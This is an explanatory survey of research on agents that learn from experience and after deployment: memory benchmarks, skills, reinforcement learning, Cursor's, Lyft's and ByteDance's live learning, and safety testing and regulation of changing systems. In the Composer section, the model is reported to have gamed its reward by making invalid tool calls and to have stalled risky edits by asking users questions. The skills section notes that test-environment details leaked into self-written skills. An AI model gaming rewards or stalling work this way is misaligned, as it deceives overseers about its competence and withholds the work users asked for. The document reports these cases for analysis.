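An experimenter can also freeze an agent's memory, keeping its contents but preventing updates. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports a test that transferred an agent's memory from one user to another with largely different tasks. The frozen memory helped moderately. When the agent kept updating it, the results were comparable to building a memory from scratch for the new user. Comparing the frozen memory with an empty one measures the benefit of past experience. The effect of further learning is the change in performance when the agent updates that memory instead of leaving it frozen.

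### Examples with random labels

In an early form of in-context learning, the input contained a short list of examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models learn from the pairing of reviews and labels. They usually gave the models 16 examples, with either correct or random labels, and also ran them without examples. The six models ranged from 774 million to about 175 billion parameters.

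Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. In three of four further comparisons, examples with only wrong labels still produced at least 92% of the improvement that correctly labeled examples did. Other changes had larger effects. Scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when unrelated sentences replaced the example inputs, and by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the model had to produce a label itself. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

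Comparing these models with copies that saw no examples would therefore have shown a clear gain from learning, although the models had learned little about which answer goes with which input. However, some of the models scored barely above chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could do little to lower their accuracy.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated *task recognition*, identifying a familiar task and applying what the model already knows, from *task learning*, picking up a new mapping from the examples. To isolate task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols. Positive reviews might be labeled 1 in one test and 0 in the next, so the model could learn which label meant "positive" only from the examples.

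Accuracy rose with model size and number of examples when the labels were arbitrary symbols, but stayed flat when the labels were random. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary correct labels, while small models didn't improve with more examples. Min and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to large models. Pan and colleagues concede that even a large model might be matching the symbols to patterns from its original training, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognize a task and to learn one compete during that training, and that more competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

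Later models still gain something from misleading material. *TR-ICRL* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B answered more accurately after fake reward messages than with none, though less accurately than after real ones. One explanation is that the model's first answer to a hard question is usually wrong, so even a fake message calling it wrong is often correct and prompts the model to reconsider.

Agents built on newer models can also rely too heavily on their context. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task on a service whose documentation didn't explain what some of its numbers meant. The request explained them, for example by stating that priority 4 was the highest. After the service silently reversed such a scale, the agents' first attempt at a later task always used the old meaning. The agents clearly used the mapping they had been given, though this test differs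 from the random-label test because a stated rule is easier to pick up than one implied by examples.

### The same agent with and without its past

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of problems in which an agent can discover things that a model couldn't know from training. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The fewer exploratory queries it uses, the higher its score. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format.

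They ran each system once with its accumulated history and once with a fresh start for every problem. The gain is the difference as a share of the room for improvement:

(score with history − score without) / (maximum − score without)

If a system scores 0.6 without history and 0.7 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The highest gain in the study was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in its context. These are the results for GPT-5.4, which they tested with the most kinds of memory:

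| What GPT-5.4 carried forward | Gain | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected memories (Mem0) | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Its whole history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| A coding agent's compressed history (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| A "playbook" updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Its own notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform the playbook and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it on gain. Neither their study nor *Continual Learning Exam* tested systems that update their weights, so the results don't cover test-time training.

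The gains varied a lot between tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history clearly improved at forecasting sales and monitoring radio channels, but barely improved at poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase or forecasting disease outbreaks.

In the radio task, the agent has to report all the channels in use, including those that are silent in the current scan. A copy that starts afresh cannot know about the silent ones, so part of the gain comes from keeping a list of past sightings, which a simple fixed program could do. The comparison is also with a copy frozen at the start rather than with the best policy available beforehand. Someone who knew the database could have written down its conventions and given them to an agent that never learns.

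### How order and stored failures affect the result

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compared more than ten memory methods on sequences of tasks, using models that are now old. In four simulated worlds where an agent must take many steps to reach a goal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 24% of tasks with the basic setup and on 78% with ReMem, which lets the agent reason about its memory and tidy it as it works.

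Not all 54 points can be credited to experience, because an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, without storing any procedures, reached 57%. On exam-style questions, the same model scored 0.54 without memory, 0.58 with ReMem, and below 0.50 with two other memory methods. Gains correlated with the similarity of the tasks in a set, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude.

The order of the tasks also mattered. On two of the simulated worlds, a simpler method that retrieves similar past tasks succeeded 57% of the time when easy tasks came first and 69% when hard tasks did. ReMem's success rate rose from 77% to 81%. Wei and colleagues suggest that lessons from hard tasks transfer better. The simpler method's 12-point gain is larger than many of the differences between methods, so a ranking based on one order could easily change with another.

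Performance also depended on what the agent kept in memory. When the memory included failed attempts as well as successes, Claude's success rate on one set of science tasks fell from 46% to 27% with the simpler method. It did not fall as sharply with ReMem, which can discard bad entries.

### Faster research with little change in the final result

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on machine-learning research. Each agent worked through three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each. A persistent agent kept its session and files throughout, while a reset agent started every problem from scratch.

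A second measure, besides the final result, was the best score reached so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. Suppose both agents score 0 until they reach their final score of 0.8, which takes the persistent agent 3 minutes and the reset agent 9. Their averages are 0.8 × 27/30 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 21/30 = 0.56. The persistent agent's average is 0.16 higher only because it reached the same score sooner.

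| Agent | Reset agent's final score | Change in final score | Change in average over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |

The persistent agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through and 1.2 points at the deadline. Experience mostly helped them get a first working solution sooner, by about 9 minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. The small losses for the two strongest agents may be noise, because most of the comparisons use a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.6-Sol comparison three times, the change in final score varied by up to 0.75 points.

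In a separate experiment on energy forecasting, every agent started afresh, with at most written summaries of earlier findings. Some agents got summaries from related problems, some got them from unrelated problems, and some got none. The unrelated summaries served as a control because they made the input longer without adding relevant knowledge. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant summaries improved the final result by similar amounts. As with random labels, part of the benefit evidently didn't depend on whether the content suited the task.

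### Supplied skills and self-written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skills on 87 tasks, from wet-lab analysis to software engineering, for 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills that people had selected raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. But the agents received these procedures before they started, like the table in the lamp robot's memory, rather than learning them from their own experience.

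For three combinations, the agents also wrote skills for themselves:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Supplied skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills hurt performance in all three cases, but this isn't strong evidence against learning from experience. One session read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A new session then attempted the task. The first session had no attempts or results to learn from, so its skills could contain little beyond what the model already knew or could see in the files.

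The transcripts that Li and colleagues examined suggest several reasons why the new skills failed to help. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened or mentioned them. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills took effort away from the task. One skill had the wrong unit for a 3D scan, millimetres, and the agents that relied on it got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. In the clearest success, the agent that wrote the skills had worked inside the test environment and recorded details of the specific task, which gave the solving agent clues to the answer.

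The size of the harm also depends on the benchmark version. *SoK* (2026) reports that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points in an earlier version, with different tasks and agents. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores are hard to compare across versions because the tasks, skills and environments have changed.

Supplied skills lengthen the agent's input, but length alone is unlikely to explain their benefit, because very comprehensive skills added only 0.7 points, while compact and standard-length ones added 19.0 and 21.5. Length could still explain some of the benefit, since Li and colleagues had no control with irrelevant text of equal length.

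### When the world changes and the agent doesn't check

Xu and colleagues went on to measure how much out-of-date experience costs. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether a field had the name "attendees" or "guests". An agent did one task successfully and then a similar one, either on the same version or on the other. The services accepted outdated requests without an error and simply ignored what they didn't recognise. Across six models, when the documentation left out what a number meant, agents succeeded at these rates:

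| Earlier experience | Success on the final task |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63% |
| On the current version | 100% |
| On the other version | 23% |

Experience therefore raised success by 37 points when the service had not changed and lowered it by 40 points when it had. If c is the chance of a change, an experienced agent succeeds with probability 1 − 0.77c, which exceeds a newcomer's 0.63 only when c is below about 48%. With complete documentation, newcomers already succeeded on 88–100% of tasks, so experience could add little, and a change still reduced success to 26–49%.

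The agents failed because they stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% of experienced agents searched it before acting, and they were no more cautious when their experience was out of date. With complete documentation, their success rate after a change was 46% if they had done one earlier task and 26% if they had done ten. Keeping experience as notes, retrieved memories or saved scripts caused the same problem, though less severely than keeping the full conversation.

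Telling the agents that the service had been updated barely helped. Instructing them to check the stored result and correct it raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it, but required more than twice as many model calls. Qwen3.8-Flash checked its results without being told to and nearly always recovered. An agent with out-of-date experience can therefore still score well if it routinely checks its results.

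Experience can mislead an agent even when nothing has changed. *STRATA* (2026) describes a science task that an agent without memory solved. On the same task, an agent with memory retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly and scored −100.

### Which agents benefit

Weaker models often gain more from stored experience, as *LifeMem* (2026) found in five kinds of task. *REM* (2026) gave the same memory to five coding models. The three that solved fewer than a third of the problems unaided gained between 1 and about 4 points. The two strongest scored lower with every kind of memory, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. This may be because a strong model can already find the fault in a program, so notes about other faults only distract it.

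Most of these results come from single runs, and the pattern isn't universal. In the skills test, GPT-5.5 in Codex had one of the highest scores without skills and still gained 19.7 points when it was supplied with them. Expert procedures can contain information that even a strong model lacks, whereas a record of a model's own past work may contain little that it couldn't work out again.

Complex memory methods can also do no better than simple ones. *Memory Tax* (2026) let agents build up experience on training tasks, then froze their memory for the test. On tool-use tasks, several elaborate methods did worse than showing the agent the most similar past tasks.

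### Second attempts

*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one setting, the agent gets a single submission per level. In the other, an agent that fails is told which category of requirement it missed and may try once more. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, the feedback and second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels.

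The second setting adds both feedback and an extra attempt, so the 5.3-point gain does not measure learning alone. An agent with a 40% chance of passing a level on each independent attempt would have a 64% chance with two attempts, even if it learned nothing. The increase could be larger over a whole task, because each pass gives the agent access to another level. Allowing a second submission without feedback would separate the two effects.

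Reporting only the best of several runs can hide or exaggerate a gain. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) scored research agents by both the average and the best of three runs. Experience from other tasks raised GPT's average by 0.063 but its best run by only 0.022, so it mainly made bad runs rarer. GLM's best run improved by 0.067, more than its average, which rose by 0.040.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

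A similar dispute concerns training before release. Developers often improve a language model by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The trained model's higher scores might reflect a new ability or only greater reliability at something the original, or *base*, model could already do.

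One measure for telling these apart is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one on 30% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. After training, it solves the easier one on 90% and the harder one never. The average over both problems is:

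| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that training had nearly tripled a model's score for a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it could ever solve. They found this pattern across several families of models and concluded that all of the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models.

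A high pass@256 is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing succeeds at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The trained model is also far more useful to somebody who needs one answer and can't check 256. Its measured competence on a single attempt has risen, whether or not the training taught it anything new.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is the most direct response to the claim that reinforcement learning alone mostly sharpens abilities a model already has. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, so training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the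 range of problems a model solves within 256 attempts. But the new reasoning came from the teacher's guidance, and reinforcement learning consolidated it, so the result doesn't contradict the claim about reinforcement learning alone.

The 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* made the case for sharpening look stronger. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Nearly three-quarters of the gain appeared without any information about which answers were right. However, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test.

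Researchers have offered three explanations for why training with random rewards improves Qwen's mathematics scores. The first is that *clipping*, which limits how far a single update can change the model, may favour habits the model already has. Qwen often reasons by writing code, which helps with mathematics. The second is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The third is that strong models benefit from random rewards in general, since some models outside the Qwen family improved too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

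*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt also matters. When models were trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the strings. The instruction can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

The model still appears to learn something from correct rewards. They added 7.7 points more than random rewards did even on the suspect test, and only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark that the model could not have seen.

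## Systems in use that learn after release

Reinforcement learning usually stops before an agent goes into service. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself, and AlphaGo trained extensively before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but neither learned during its matches. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi call this practice *train-then-fix*. Developers train a policy, freeze it and release it, then train again once its performance has dropped too far.

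They accept that this worked for the famous game-playing systems, whose environments stayed the same, were easy to simulate, or mattered only briefly. They object that systems such as recommenders and ride-hailing services often don't learn from the information they keep receiving about their performance.

### The case for continuing to learn

The argument applies to what *Position* calls *measurable deployment*. The agent must lack the capacity or resources to reach an optimal policy (which excludes solved checkers), and it must still receive a reliable reward signal. A robot vacuum cleaner in a home, for example, gets only sporadic feedback, and a worn sensor can corrupt what an agent learns. Developers should also check that performance falls without intervention and that periodic retraining is too slow, costly or limited.

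Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi identify four sources of change after release. An agent's own actions can change its environment, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Outside conditions change too, because of seasons, markets or wear. The agent's owners may change their goals. Finally, the agent will meet situations that its training never covered, including rare disasters.

A change of goals is a weaker reason than the others for letting an agent keep learning after release, because the agent will continue to get better at the old goals until somebody rewrites the reward.

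The argument also has a gap. If no reachable policy is optimal, the best possible agent may well be one that keeps learning, but a particular learner can still do worse than its own frozen copy, as the simulated ant did. A fixed policy with a good memory might also handle much of the change, and *Position* leaves open whether a language model's limited context is enough for this. The paper's own experiment, the rusting pendulum, compared a learner only with earlier copies of itself, so the argument depends heavily on the commercial cases.

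### Cursor's coding models

Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains Tab on users' responses to its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

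0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%. The training method needs responses to the current version of the model, which means that Cursor has to release each new version before it can compute the next update. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming that users made the same number of requests, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement is that they rejected fewer. If they used to accept 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and reject 49 instead of 70.

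*Position* presents these figures as an example of the benefit of learning that never stops. However, Jain describes no frozen copy running alongside the new model, and the training also introduced a reward for holding back doubtful suggestions, which a fixed filter can also do. According to an analysis that Jain cites, GitHub Copilot had such a filter in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor could have measured the benefit of continued learning by keeping an old version running for some users and recording how far it fell behind.

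Acceptance is also an imperfect measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on it can favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, but its published acceptance rate does not.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes applying a similar method to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. This is a better design than comparing a new model with its predecessor's past results. But Jackson and colleagues don't specify how old the comparison version was or whether it differed in other ways.

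### Lyft's matching system

Lyft matches waiting riders with available drivers every few seconds. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that also considers where each trip will leave the driver. It estimates V(s), the amount that a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. After a trip with fare r and duration d that ends in situation s′, the basic update is

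V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is the step size and γ discounts later earnings. Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225, and a driver gets a $45 trip to a place where the estimate is $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth $245, so a step size of 0.1 raises the Oakland estimate to $227.

Earlier ride-hailing systems learned such values from past records and then kept them fixed for a week or so. Lyft's system updates them continuously. When drivers were scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, its estimates rose above the previous week's and later fell.

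Lyft tested the system by switching whole regions back and forth between the old and new methods for a month in 2021. It couldn't divide users into two groups because both groups would share the same drivers. If the new method spread drivers more evenly around a city, riders in the control group would benefit too. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so the experiment needed unusually long blocks of time.

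Under the new method, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and riders cancelled 3% less often. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year.

This is good evidence that the new system was better than the old one, but much weaker evidence for learning after release. The old system did not look ahead and had no estimates of future earnings to freeze, so the experiment combined two changes, looking ahead and updating the estimates. A fixed table of last month's values for each place and hour of the week would already contain the regular daily and weekly patterns, and live updates would add only what the table misses, such as an unusual New Year's Eve. A third condition, with values frozen a week earlier, would have shown how much of the $30 million came from the updates.

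### A closer comparison at ByteDance

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to that third condition in *Monolith*. Monolith is a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. On one live advertising model, they compared training on users' actions as they arrived with training in batches on stored data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as an advert that somebody clicked, above a negative one. AUC was 14% to 18% better with continuous training on each of seven days. They don't report how often the batch-trained model was updated, so that model may not have been fully frozen.

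The effect was much smaller on a public set of advertising data. There, the models trained on five days of records and then predicted clicks over the next two, either with further training or without it:

| Time between updates | AUC with further training | AUC without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Continued training helped at every interval, but updates every five hours already provided about two-thirds of the benefit of updates every half-hour.

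Every minute or so, ByteDance's live products update mainly the lists of numbers that represent individual users and items. They update the network's general weights only once a day, and Liu and colleagues noticed no obvious loss from this. The lists work partly as a memory of what each user has liked recently, so a fixed network that received each user's latest clicks as input might recover some of the gain.

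### Whether the engineers' retraining counts

Cursor Tab is a fixed policy between updates, and Cursor replaces it with an updated model every couple of hours. The agent therefore learns only if the training pipeline counts as part of it, along with the model a user is running.

*Position* accepts periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but it distinguishes agents by who decides when and how to update them. If engineers decide, their knowledge limits what the agent can adapt to, whereas an agent that decides for itself could respond to changes the engineers hadn't noticed.

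Composer's engineers noticed two problems that its training pipeline didn't fix, and changed the training in response. They had originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if this had continued.

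Composer's later competence is therefore partly the engineers' work. To measure what the automatic learning contributes, a company would have to compare the model that keeps learning with a frozen one while the engineers change neither.

### How long a safety test stays valid

The main objection to learning after release is about safety. Evaluators can test a frozen system in the form people will use, but a learning system can change after the test. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could become unsafe if malicious users feed it bad data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

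One ordinary update can invalidate an old result. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites a hypothesis-testing agent that was supposed to report a false discovery at most 10% of the time. Its estimated rate was 8.2% with one Claude model and 78% with another.

*Position* replies that fixed systems aren't a safe alternative, because they either get worse as the world changes or need people to intervene, which has its own risks. This is a fair reason to test a fixed system more than once, but it doesn't mean that a learning system's test results stay valid for any longer. If a fixed system's score falls, the world or the test must have changed, whereas a learning system's score can also fall because the system itself has changed.

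Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, show how to separate the two. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and they consider a model that its maker updates together with its test data. Let S(new, old) be the new model's score on the old data, and so on. They define

learning = S(new, new) − S(old, new)

potential = S(old, old) − S(old, new)

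Learning is the new model's gain over the previous model on the same data, and potential is how much harder the new data are for the previous model than the old data were. The change in the reported score is learning minus potential. In one of the paper's examples, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 with no learning, because the new test is easier. Similarly, in a simulation with chest X-rays, the highest score came on the set of patients that was easiest for the previous model.

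Repeated testing also gives unsafe versions many chances to pass. If each of 20 unsafe versions has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Using the same test cases every time doesn't solve this problem, because a version could behave correctly only on those cases, much as the Brute could replay only the games it had memorised.

Sun and colleagues propose freezing each new version and testing it on freshly simulated data before release. They allow only a small total probability of ever approving a bad version, and divide most of it among the updates. Update number r gets the fraction

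6/(π²r²)

of this amount, which is 61% for the first update, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The fractions never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow. The price is that later versions need somewhat more test data.

The new procedure was tested on two AI agents, one that judged whether two drug products were equivalent and one that decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Another model proposed ten updates in each run. The agents were supposed to make false claims at most 5% of the time. Their error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without the procedure, but stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4% with it. With the procedure, the agents had 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that the best valid updates would have given them.

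The guarantee covers only the kinds of situation that the evaluators simulate. It also requires a frozen version to test, which suits a model like Composer but not one that changes after every taxi ride. For a model that keeps changing, evaluators could test the learning rule by running it through many simulated lifetimes, but they would have to guess what experiences real users will give it.

### Rules for approving changes in advance

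Regulators have mostly dealt with this by asking developers to specify the changes beforehand. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the developer determined the changes at the first assessment and documented them. A July 2026 law has since amended the Act, and the Commission's page does not yet show the new wording of this article. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amendments.

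*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European policy institute CERRE, interprets the exception as covering learning only within the limits of the original risk assessment. It leaves unclear whether the exception covers routine retraining. For example, an employer might retrain a hiring system on the last twelve months of applications and slightly change how it treats different groups. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for continuous monitoring that feeds into periodic reassessment. European legislators have postponed the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, so there is little practical experience with any of this.

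In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a plan for future changes and avoid filing a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that the plan should limit the range of automatic updates and state how often to expect them. The guidance allows for continuously updated devices, but in late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

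Approving each system's changes separately can miss problems. In an example from CERRE, one hospital program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan approved in advance, and its accuracy improves. The alarm program hasn't changed, but its old test doesn't cover the inputs it now receives, and it may start to miss patients who are getting worse.
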